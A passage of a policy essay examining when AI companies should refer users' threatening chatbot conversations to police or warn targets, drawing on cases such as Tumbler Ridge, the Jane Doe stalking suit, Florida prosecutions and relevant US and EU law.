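Under the criteria that Cheon and colleagues propose, a place can also be a target, so the mall would have counted. But warning the mall would not have protected the victims, since Van Rootselaar attacked her own family and a school. A referral could have helped only by leading the police to her.

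Imminence was probably the bigger obstacle. OpenAI's staff found no imminent planning in June 2025, and they were right in the ordinary sense of the word, because the attack was eight months away. That is a strong argument against strictly requiring imminence. The looser Canadian version of imminence in *Smith v. Jones*, which can cover a later attack, would have suited the case better.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* states that police had earlier seized guns from Van Rootselaar over concerns about her mental health. The source is weak, but if it is correct, the police had information that would have made the conversations look much more serious. But they might also have visited her in June, found nothing illegal and closed the file long before February.

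The case is also a poor guide to how low the threshold should be, because it is famous for how it ended. A killer went unreported under the old threshold, but the case can't be used to estimate how many harmless people would be reported to the police under a lower one. OpenAI's staff also debated reporting the Texas teenager, who is not known to have hurt anybody.

A referral is more useful when the target is identifiable, as Dana is, because the police can find and protect her. A company should treat an identifiable target as a reason to refer a conversation, but not as a requirement.

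### The dispute between investigators and lawyers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's staff disagreed about how often the company should report users to the police. According to Mint's retelling of a Wall Street Journal report, investigators, lawyers and staff from operations and product policy met to review about ten cases and settle the criteria for referral. The investigators wanted to report far more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year. The lawyers, reportedly echoing Altman, argued for more privacy. One of the cases involved a high-school student in Tennessee whom OpenAI had reported for apparently planning a school shooting.

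The company has serious reasons for restraint. Officers who arrive unannounced at a young person's home can badly frighten the whole family, and the company cannot undo the visit if it has misread the chat. Such a mistake can lead to an arrest, as it did for the Tennessee girl who made an offensive joke on a school account. Because attackers are so rare, slightly lowering the threshold for referral could mean referring many more innocent people for each additional dangerous one.

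This argument is strongest for the outburst and weaker when a user has shown staff a real weapon. It also depends on the only choices being to tell the police or tell no one, which is less true for teenagers than it used to be. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their child's account over violence. A parent can quickly find out whether the gun in a photo is a toy. The user who threatens Dana is an adult, so this option isn't available.

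Each side in the meeting probably overestimated the risk of the mistake it knew best, because investigators spend their days on the most frightening conversations and lawyers have to defend disclosures that go wrong. OpenAI could reduce this bias by requiring any manager who overrules an investigator to write down why, and by having someone from outside the company read a sample of those decisions.

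CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, describes reported talks between Solomon and Altman about a further step, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it, but it would also show private conversations to more strangers. The experts would have to decide within hours to be of any use to Dana.

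### From 30 a year to 200 a quarter

OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would make more than 800 a year, compared with 15 to 30 a year previously.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the older figure comes from unnamed sources, who may have counted differently. Its cause is also unclear. OpenAI may have detected more threats, referred a larger share of those it detected, or worked through old cases. If the looser criteria explain most of the increase, OpenAI has largely adopted the investigators' position.

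Rijo notes that OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. OpenAI did claim that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and supported this with links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son, whose lawyer says he is innocent. Because OpenAI chose both examples and one is disputed, they are weak evidence about the other 200 or so referrals.

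### When staff read a threat too late

Even perfect criteria don't help if nobody applies them in time. The Observer has reported a backlog of several months in reviewing flagged conversations, and a case that staff read only after the date named in the threat had passed.

Staff can review conversations much faster when a company aims for speed. An OpenAI executive told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content from teenagers' accounts before the company notifies parents, and that it aims to do so within an hour. It does not always succeed. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the charity Common Sense Media linked a dozen test accounts to parents' accounts and spent up to an hour on each writing about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but no alert arrived. OpenAI said that alerts can take a few hours to start working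 after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may also have caused a delay.

The threshold for flagging a conversation should take the review backlog into account. Lowering the threshold sends more conversations to the same reviewers, so each one waits longer, and a real threat can go unread behind hundreds of conversations in which users are only venting about work. A company that lowers it therefore has to hire more reviewers or sort the queue well. Software could move any conversation that mentions both a weapon and a time to the front, even if it cannot determine whether the user is serious.

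### What the Community Safety Report should contain

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that it has not committed itself to giving referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. To let outsiders judge how well its reviews work, the report would need to give:

- the number of conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged and staff read, and how many of those reviews ended in a dismissal, a warning, a ban or a referral;
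- the number of people referred, by country and by whether they threatened a particular person, a place or the public in general;
- the time from flag to first reading and from flag to referral, including the slowest cases;
- what the police found, such as a weapon, signs of preparation or nothing of concern, and how often they never replied;
- how often managers overruled a reviewer who wanted to refer someone, and how often an appeal reversed a ban;
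- how many banned users came back, and how many flagged users whom OpenAI did not refer went on to commit serious violence.

OpenAI already does some of this for child sexual abuse material. It publishes the exact number of reports it sends to the American centre that passes them to the police, which was 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025 also explains that the company may send several reports about one user. "Over 200 referrals" needs the same explanation, since it could mean 200 people or considerably fewer.

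Some of these figures will be hard to collect. Police may not tell a company what they found, and a breakdown could identify someone in a country with only two referrals, so OpenAI would have to group small countries together. The count of violent users it chose not to refer would also be incomplete, because the company would have to learn an attacker's name and match it to an account. That count is still the most direct test of the threshold, and in the Tumbler Ridge case the public learned of the earlier ban from a newspaper.

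## Whom to tell, and how much to hand over

A company that takes the gun message seriously could refer it to the police, but it could also tell Dana, someone close to the user or a crisis team. Each could do something different about it.

| Recipient | What telling them can prevent | What it risks | What the company must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | An attack, if officers find the user or Dana in time | A frightening or violent visit to a harmless person | Who and where the user is, and which force covers the area |
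| Dana | An attack at a place or time she can avoid | Panic, a confrontation, exposure of the user's private words | Which Dana it is, a safe way to reach her, her language |
| Relative or chosen contact | Use of a gun that the contact can remove | Telling the target's enemy, or the target, by accident | Who the contact is, and how they relate to both people |
| Crisis team | Violence or suicide by someone who will accept help | Delay, or a visit the team cannot make safely | Where the user is now, their language, and what local services exist |
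| Nobody | The harm of a needless intrusion | An attack that someone could have stopped | Enough to judge that the danger is low |

The police can do the most about the gun message, but they have to find the user or Dana first. An account may contain little more than an email address and an IP address that points to a city, or to the wrong country if the user hides their location. If a report goes to the wrong force at half past five, it may not be passed to the right one by six.

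The user's brother could lock up the gun without a police visit. OpenAI already has a procedure for alerting a contact the user has chosen. But people choose that contact for their own emergencies, and someone who threatens a wife or a father may have chosen that same person. The company has to check that the contact isn't the person being threatened before it sends an alert.

A crisis team sends mental health workers to calm and assess someone. Many places have no such team, and the workers may not approach an armed person without police. Families have criticised OpenAI for not using these gentler options when the user was the one at risk. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes a suit by a Canadian mother whose daughter allegedly expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times. The mother complains that OpenAI alerted neither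 a crisis provider nor the family. In Dana's case, a relative or crisis worker might help the user but not think to warn Dana.

A California therapist would have to try to reach Dana as well as the police, because the therapist's duty exists to protect her. No large AI company promises to warn the person threatened. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) names only law enforcement and government agencies as recipients in an emergency. Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI use wording broad enough to permit a warning to Dana.

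### The Jane Doe lawsuit

One woman who is suing OpenAI already knew that her former boyfriend was stalking her, so she did not need a warning, and she says she warned the company.

*Complaint* (Moghaddas, 2026), written by the lawyer for a woman suing as Jane Doe, alleges that a man used ChatGPT to write dozens of reports about her in the style of a clinical assessment and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Doe has not seen his chats, and her account relies on material he sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he blind-copied her.

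According to those emails, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, but restored the account the next day and apologised for a mistake. He soon sent OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that identified Doe by her full name. The team replied only about his trouble getting back into his paid subscription.

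On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered more documents. The next day OpenAI's support staff replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that they were reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more.

His messages then became more threatening. In a voicemail on 31 December, he warned Doe that she did not have much time if she wanted to walk away with her legs intact. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. On 8 April he won his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. The court also dismissed the charges, according to *Ex Parte Application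 for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (Moghaddas, 2026).

That day Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to close his account, tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT, alert the police and anyone else he had targeted, and give her his complete chat logs. They say OpenAI agreed only to suspend the account and take some steps to stop him opening another, pending a full review. Doe sued on 9 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the logs by 17 April.

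OpenAI said that it was reviewing Doe's filing, had suspended the relevant accounts and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. If "the situation" means the stalking, this contradicts the reply that Doe says she received in November, but it may mean only the man's release.

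The outcome of the May hearing does not seem to have been reported, and Doe's claims remain allegations. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) had grouped twelve other ChatGPT lawsuits under one judge, and it is unclear whether Doe's has since joined them. In a separate Florida case over a university shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company would find it harder to argue that it could not have known if the person suing had written to it about the user by name.

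Doe's complaint is less convincing about August than about November. It faults the employee who restored the account for overlooking a chat titled "Violence list expansion", but Doe knows of that title only from a screenshot the man sent her in late September. The chat may not have existed when OpenAI restored the account.

Her November report described harassment and stalking but no threat to kill her, so it might not have met OpenAI's standard for telling the police. That does not explain why nobody answered her request for a ban.

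### What a report from the target adds

A complaint from the target gives the reviewer a second source and can describe what the user has done outside the chat. Doe told OpenAI that the man had harassed her for seven months and was sending the reports to people she knew. A threat assessor would treat that as evidence of fixation and of conduct.

Her report was also easy to check. She had forwarded an email that the man sent to OpenAI the same day, so staff could have compared it with the copy in their own inbox, then searched for his address and found the August ban.

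Such a report can raise the estimated probability of an attack considerably. Suppose a reviewer starts from 0.4%, the lower of the two estimates for users whom staff had already confirmed as dangerous. Nobody has measured how much more likely targets are to report a user who will attack than one who won't, but if they are ten times as likely, a report raises the probability to almost 4%. That is above the 2% at which sending armed police became worthwhile in the invented example. If they are 50 times as likely, the probability rises to about 17%.

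People can also make false reports, perhaps to get a former partner's account closed. The sender's email address proves little, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) quotes Doe's claim that the man had faked her company email. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence they can check, such as an original message or a court order, and compare it with the account.

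When the company has reached a decision, it should also tell the person who made the report. It can do that without revealing anything the user typed, and she will know whether she has to look for help elsewhere.

### What the law permits and requires

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets clinicians disclose a patient's information to someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat, if they believe in good faith that the disclosure is necessary to do so. The rule expressly allows disclosure to the target of the threat, but does not itself require it. HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and firms that handle health data for them, so it does not normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot, even if the user treats it as a therapist.

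The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), is narrower. It lets a provider disclose the contents of a communication only to a governmental entity, and only if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require the provider to disclose anything.

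Dana is not a governmental entity. The Act also defines "contents" to include the substance or meaning of a message, so even a paraphrase of the threat could count. If the Act covers chatbots, a company that wanted to warn her would need another exception, such as the user's consent. It could give her account details that reveal no content, but a name without the threat would tell her very little. This may be one reason companies write about telling the police but not about telling the target.

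The Act also defines a governmental entity as an American one. On a strict reading, a company would have to send a Canadian user's messages to an American agency, which could then contact the Canadian police.

Whether the Act applies to chatbots is uncertain. Congress passed it in 1986 to cover services that carry messages and services that store or process data for customers. A ChatGPT user sends messages to OpenAI's own software, so OpenAI might count as the intended recipient, and the Act lets a recipient agree to disclosure. The Act protects stored data only if the provider has no authority to read it for purposes other than storage and processing. It may therefore not protect users' chats with a company that trains its models on them.

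Judge Kahn's order doesn't settle whether the Act protects ChatGPT logs. The Act has no exception for private lawsuits, so the order would be hard to justify if the logs were protected. But he was ruling on an emergency request and may not have considered the question. If the Act does not apply, a company is freer to warn Dana, but also to disclose chats when nobody is in danger.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot identify the member state, it must inform Europol or the authorities where it is based. Article 18 does not require the service to tell the target.

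The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by users, at their request. ChatGPT seems to fit, since it saves what users type and upload. It could qualify even though nobody else reads the chats, because private cloud storage also counts as hosting. But people use a chatbot mainly to get new text, and storing the conversation is incidental. No court seems to have decided the question.

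The answer would matter because Article 18 requires only a suspicion, whereas OpenAI looks for an "imminent and credible" risk. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company, which according to the same policy "may" disclose data in an emergency. If Article 18 applies, "may" is too weak, because the company would have a duty to disclose. But that duty begins only when the company becomes aware of the information, which gives it a perverse incentive to have staff read fewer flagged conversations.

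### Should the company contact Dana itself?

Dana could act on a warning within minutes, by leaving through the front door or staying with colleagues. She may also know something that changes the assessment, such as whether the user has waited outside her home. Telling the police does not guarantee that she will hear about the threat. In the Tarasoff case, the campus police questioned Poddar and let him go, and nobody told Tarasoff.

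If a company knows only that a user is furious at someone named Dana, it could warn the wrong person. That would frighten a stranger and reveal what the user said in confidence, without protecting anyone. Even the right Dana might mistake an unexpected email from an AI company for a scam. If she believes it, she might confront the user, who could then act sooner. If the user is her partner, he may see the warning on her phone before she does.

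False alarms would hurt the people the warnings were meant to protect. If only one in 250 confirmed users would attack, a company that warned every target would needlessly frighten about 249 people for each one in danger, and some of those 249 would change jobs or move house. A therapist who calls a target can explain how serious the threat seems and answer questions, which is harder for a stranger at a company.

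The company should usually tell the police first and ask them to warn Dana, since officers can confirm who she is and help her stay safe afterwards. The company should contact her directly if it is sure of her identity, an attack seems close and the police cannot reach her in time, provided the law allows it. Companies could deal with part of the legal problem by having users agree to such warnings in the terms of service, though few users would read that term in advance.

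Most of the objections to warning a target are much weaker when the target has already contacted the company. OpenAI had Doe's email address, and she knew who was harassing her. If staff had found a threat against her in his chats, they could have told her without startling someone who suspected nothing.

### How much to send

When police make an emergency request, OpenAI requires them to describe the emergency, say which records they want and for what period, and explain how the data would help avert the danger. Nobody requires this of OpenAI when it starts the referral itself, but its reviewers could write down the same information before they send anything.

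For the gun message, the police need the threat, the details that identify the user and Dana, the exchanges just before and after the threat, and a note of what the company has not verified, such as whether the gun exists. Dana would need to know who made the threat, the time and place the user mentioned for attacking her, and which police force to call, but not the user's opinions of her. The brother needs to hear only that the user is in crisis and that he should lock up the gun.

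Sending too little can mislead the police. One chat title in Doe's complaint is "Fetal suffocation calculation", which sounds like a plan to kill babies. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. The complaint supports this guess, because it also lists a document of his called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". An officer who received only the chat title would probably have drawn a much more alarming conclusion.

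Doe, by contrast, asked for the man's complete logs. She argued that she could not protect herself without knowing what he was planning, and that the logs would help her obtain a further protective order. According to IBTimes UK, one of her lawyers said the man had threatened her again since his release and that OpenAI could provide information about his whereabouts and plans. Her need was serious, but the man claimed to have spent thousands of hours with ChatGPT, much of it on his health, and he was not a party to the case and could not object.

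Giving the logs to her lawyers protects his privacy only slightly. A judge could instead appoint an independent person to search them for mentions of Doe, her family, weapons and plans, and pass on only those passages. That would take longer, so urgent warnings should not wait for it.

### Threats typed to send police to someone else's door

Some people report a fake emergency to send armed police to an enemy's home, a practice called swatting. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch after a hoax call sent them to his address. The call resulted from a quarrel between online gamers that did not involve Finch.

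Chatbot referrals could give hoaxers another way to send police to someone's home. Someone could open an account in Dana's name, type her address, threaten to shoot her neighbours and wait for the company to call the police. Officers might be less sceptical of that report than of an anonymous call, because it would come from a well-known company whose staff had reviewed it.

A reviewer can look for signs of a hoax. People who are venting rarely type their full home address, so a new account that contains little except a confession and an address is suspicious. The reviewer can also compare the name with the payment details, and the address with where the user connects from. These checks will fail if the hoaxer is using Dana's real account on her own laptop, although a sudden change in writing style might reveal the hoax.

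None of this should delay a referral when an attack may be minutes away. The company should tell the police that it has only typed words and cannot confirm who typed them. Officers can then call the house or watch it before they approach with guns drawn.

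## What happens after the police are told

Once the police have a referral, they can arrest the user, and prosecutors can then use the chat as evidence. In 2026, reports from OpenAI and Anthropic led to felony charges against two people in Florida.

### The man who threatened his former girlfriend

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he was going to kill his former girlfriend, whom he had dated for about six months. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that he described where she spent her time and how jealous he was of other men in her life. He also wrote about waiting for her in a gym car park with flowers and killing her if she rejected him. Infobae's *Condenan a hombre de Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026), which draws on the arrest papers, adds that he spoke of a murder-suicide and said he was tracking her schedule. He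 claimed to have bought an AR-15-style rifle, a Glock pistol, a shotgun and latex gloves.

OpenAI reported the man to the FBI, which told the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) dates OpenAI's report to May, after about two months of such messages. In one, he said he would kill the woman by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) dates that message to March, so his deadline had probably passed weeks before any local officer heard of it.

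Deputies went to check on the woman. She said she had ended the relationship by phone because he was jealous and controlling, and had feared how he would react. He had kept calling and texting from new numbers after she blocked him, and she had saved screenshots of sexual and threatening messages. Detectives compared these anonymous messages with the chats and found details that only he was likely to know. OpenAI's reviewers could not have made that comparison because they had only the chats.

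The deputy who read the chats concluded that they showed "rehearsal and planning" rather than "vague emotional outbursts". That seems right, but the records did not include ChatGPT's replies, so the deputy could not tell whether the man or the chatbot had first suggested a detail such as the flowers, or whether the man was answering a question when he mentioned guns.

The man spent two days in jail before posting $100,000 bail, and he lost his job. His lawyer said he had no criminal record, had been through a difficult mental-health episode and owned no guns, regardless of what he had told ChatGPT.

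On 13 August he pleaded guilty to making written threats to kill, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. IBTimes UK reports that he had faced up to 25 years in prison, and that the judge accepted the plea deal only after the former girlfriend agreed to it. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means he avoided a formal conviction, and put him on probation for eight years. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor for two of those years. He must also have no contact with her, stay away from guns, attend a programme for abusive partners, and have a mental health evaluation and any treatment it recommends.

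According to a machine-written summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), the referral to police plausibly prevented harm. Nobody can know whether the man would have attacked the woman, but the referral helped her either way, because he was already harassing her and the court ordered him to stop.

### The woman who used Claude as a diary

On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Lee County told Claude she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" right away. Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* reports that shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, a message from the same account mentioned a new gun and said, "This is 100% last chance I'm done." Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers contacted the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident.

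She reportedly told investigators that she used Claude as a kind of diary, and denied meaning to attack anyone (RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*). Tom's Hardware found court records of a felony charge, dated 30 September, for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. News outlets do not seem to have reported what happened there, so the charge is still only an accusation.

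Anthropic acted much faster than OpenAI had. Only four days passed between her first message and the charge.

### How the two conversations compare

A threat assessor would find most of the main warning signs in the Palm Beach chats. The man had settled on one woman, was preoccupied with her, knew her routine and had planned how to approach her. Their relationship had recently ended, and he talked about dying himself. She also described controlling behaviour and repeated unwanted contact. The evidence about guns was the weakest because he apparently didn't have any.

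The Lee County messages also contained a target, a weapon and a time, but little else that an assessor could use. No report describes her visiting or watching the sheriff's office. She wrote that she would attack at once, but she was still typing hours later. "Last chance" and "I'm done" could be signs of last resort, but people also write such things when they are exhausted or suicidal. An assessor would want to know whether she had bought a gun and what past dealings she had with the sheriff's office.

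Anthropic could reasonably report the Lee County woman's messages, because deputies can check whether a new gun exists and a reviewer cannot. But a good reason to send deputies to someone's door may not justify prosecution. The known evidence against her consists of what she typed, whereas the Palm Beach man had already acted against his target.

Other referrals have ended differently. Tom's Hardware reports that a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a Claude chat in August and claimed to have bought an AR-15. Anthropic told the police, but he was not arrested or charged. The same month, police in San Antonio arrested a 22-year-old man over queries to an Anthropic chatbot about shooting at a nearby elementary school.

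### Does typing to a chatbot count as sending a threat?

Prosecutors charged both Floridians under section 836.10 of the state's statutes. McArthur (2022), in *Felony or free speech*, quotes its wording, which breaks down into four parts:

- a person must "send, post, or transmit" something, or get someone else to do so;
- it must be "a writing or other record, including an electronic record";
- they must do this "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person";
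- it must contain a threat to "kill or do bodily harm to another person", or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism.

The offence is a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. McArthur counted at least two dozen children arrested for it in Lee County between the start of 2020 and late 2022.

Florida's statute does not require the target to receive the threat. An older version covered only threats sent to the person threatened or to a relative, but the legislature has since removed that limit. If the user wrote the gun message in Florida, it would not matter that Dana never saw it.

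Read literally, the statute probably covers a chatbot conversation, because text typed to Claude goes to Anthropic's computers, and staff may view it if the software flags it. On that reading, the reviewer who reports a threat also counts as the "another person" the crime requires.

But that reading would cover far more than chatbots. Someone who wrote a furious paragraph in an online notes app and never showed it to anyone could face 15 years in prison because an employee of the app's company was able to open the file. The words "in any manner in which it may be viewed" fit a social media post or a group chat much better, since people write those for others to see. Courts should also resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The better reading is that the writer must at least have expected a person to see the threat. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open,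 noting that text written only to an AI would need a separate legal judgment.

The Palm Beach plea leaves open whether the chats alone can support a charge. The man did not contest the charge, and he had also sent threatening messages to the woman herself, which might have supported it without the chats. The Lee County case would test the question more directly, provided the woman accused there did not send the threat to anyone else.

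In other cases the communication is much clearer. A man from Parrish, Florida, pleaded guilty in federal court after using a debt collection company's AI chatbot to threaten to kill the company's employees (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to Making Violent Online Threats*). He was writing to software, but he was using it to reach the people he threatened. CBS News' *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz* describes written-threat charges from November 2026 over emails to a sheriff's official address, where a sender can expect somebody to read them. That defendant has pleaded not guilty.

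### True threats and the First Amendment

Even if the statute covers a chat, the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a good deal of violent talk from punishment, but not what the Supreme Court calls "true threats".

The phrase comes from *Watts v. United States* (1969). At a rally in Washington, an 18-year-old who had received a draft notice said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. A court convicted him of threatening the president. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling the remark political hyperbole. It noted that he was speaking at a political rally, that his statement was conditional, and that his listeners laughed.

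In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the court described true threats as statements in which the speaker means to express a serious intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker does not have to intend to carry out the threat, because the law also protects people from fear and the disruption it causes. So the Palm Beach man's lack of guns would not in itself have been a defence.

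In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in threat cases must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the messages as threatening violence. The defendant had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. The Colorado courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, because people might hold back lawful speech for fear of misjudging how others would take it.

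Each of these cases involved human listeners or readers. It is hard to see how someone who sincerely believes that only software will process a message could be reckless about frightening a person. Prosecutors could answer that the company states in its terms that staff may read chats. But recklessness depends on what the user actually knew, and a user who never opened the terms may not have known that.

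The more clearly a company tells chatbot users that staff may read threats, the easier it becomes to prosecute anyone who types one after the warning. Users should still get the warning, because without it they may confide in the chatbot in the false belief that nobody will read what they write. But it would be bad if telling users about human review made a private outburst a crime.

### The angry call to an insurer

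In December 2024 a woman in Lakeland, Florida, was on the phone with her health insurer, which had refused her claim. Near the end of the call she said, "Delay, deny, depose. You people are next." Six days earlier, a gunman had killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York, and police had found two of those words on bullet casings at the scene.

The insurer had apparently recorded the call. It gave a transcript to the FBI, which passed it to the local police (Insurance Journal's *‘Delay, Deny’* (2024)). When an officer came to her home, she apologised, said she had used words that were in the news, and told him she had no guns and was not a danger to anyone. Police arrested her under the same Florida statute. According to LkldNow, a local news site, the judge set bail at $100,000, citing "the status of our country at this point", and released her to house arrest with a GPS monitor.

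She had communicated with a person but had not written anything, and the statute's definition of an electronic record excludes telephone calls, so the charge was doubtful from the start. A chatbot user's case raises the opposite problem, because the user has written the words but not addressed them to a person.

R. Fred Lewis, a retired justice of the Florida Supreme Court, thought the facts warranted a charge. He applied the "clear and present danger" test, an older test that the U.S. Supreme Court does not use to define true threats. Gary De Pury, a lawyer, thought the police had to act but that prosecutors could easily decline the case. A week after the arrest, prosecutors had not decided whether to pursue it, and De Pury expected them to drop it or offer a plea to a lesser charge. By then the woman had spent time in jail and paid $10,000 towards her bail.

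De Pury also said that, in her defence, he would ask whether the insurer had told its staff to be vigilant after the killing. If it had, he argued, the employee on the phone was no longer an ordinary reasonable listener. The same argument applies to reviewers at AI companies. Someone who spends all day looking for threats is well placed to decide which ones the police should check, but their reaction is a poor guide to how a reasonable person would react, which is what matters in court.

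### What the police can do

Police have options other than arrest. After the gun message, officers could visit the user, speak to the brother and make sure Dana is safe. A visit is quick and needs no proof of a crime, but it can go badly, particularly if the person is suicidal, has a weapon, or doesn't understand why armed officers have come to the door.

If the user seems seriously ill, the police can arrange a mental health assessment. Florida law lets officers take someone for an involuntary examination of up to 72 hours if the person appears mentally ill and likely to cause serious harm. This can get treatment to someone who needs it. But being furious at a manager is not an illness, and a hospital may release the person within a day, as happened with Goldstein's patient.

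Dana could ask a court for a protection order, which would make it an offence for the user to approach her. In a 2002 study of Seattle women who had reported abuse by a partner, those with year-long orders had about 80% less police-reported physical violence over the following year than those without. However, women with only temporary orders reported more psychological abuse. Women who obtain a year-long order may differ from those who don't, so the order may not explain the whole difference. An order offers little protection against someone who expects to die in the attack.

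Courts in Florida and many other states can temporarily take guns from people who appear dangerous. Researchers estimated that Connecticut's version of this law prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 seizures. The evidence on attacks against others is much weaker. A California study described 21 cases in which people sought such orders to prevent mass shootings. None of the threatened shootings had happened by the time the researchers checked, but they could not say how many would have happened otherwise. In Dana's case, the gun belongs to the brother, so even if a court forbade the user to have it, someone would still have to persuade the brother to lock it up.

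Arrest stops an attack while the person is in custody, but its later effects are less certain. In a Minneapolis experiment in the early 1980s, police responded to minor domestic assaults in one of three ways, chosen largely at random: arresting the suspect, giving advice or sending the suspect away for some hours. Arrested suspects were the least likely to be violent again. Several later experiments did not find the same benefit. In Milwaukee, researchers followed victims for more than 20 years and found that those whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died than those whose partners had only been warned. Few of these deaths were homicides, and nobody knows why the death rates differed.

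All of this research concerns people the police already had reason to know about, often because of a violent incident. Somebody who has only typed a threat may respond differently. Still, the findings suggest that officers should start with the least forceful step that would keep the target safe. For the gun message, that means securing the gun and speaking to Dana. An arrest becomes easier to justify if officers find the user waiting near the back door.

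### Should a court have to approve the use of a chat?

Few rules now stop prosecutors from using a referred chat. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government, so it generally doesn't apply to a company that scans its users' chats on its own initiative. A defendant's own words are usually admissible. The prosecution still has to prove who typed them, and Florida's evidence rules let the defence ask for the rest of a conversation when fairness requires it. In the Palm Beach case, the defence could have used that rule to bring in ChatGPT's missing replies.

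Cheon and colleagues also propose requiring prosecutors to get a judge's separate approval before using a referred chat to punish the user for the chat itself. They base this on an American law under which prosecutors need a patient's consent or a court order to use addiction treatment records against the patient. The judge could examine whether the danger was serious enough to justify the referral, and whether the user had done anything beyond typing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the chat as evidence of a different crime in the ordinary way.

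In the Palm Beach case, the stalking charge could have gone ahead without a judge's approval, and detectives could still have used the chats to show who had sent the anonymous messages. A judge would probably have approved the threat charge too, because the man was contacting the woman as well as writing about her. In Lee County, the prosecution seems to depend on two messages, so the judge's decision could determine whether there was a case. A newly bought gun would count heavily in favour of approval. If the gun did not exist, the defendant would have a strong argument that she had only written in a diary.

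Under the proposal, approval could come too late. The Palm Beach man lost his job long before any trial, and the woman who called her insurer was wearing a GPS monitor within days. To protect someone who was only venting, the judge would have to review the chat before charges, or very soon after an emergency arrest. Approval also should not depend on whether the company had published the facts that decide its referrals, because no company has, so every prosecution would fail.

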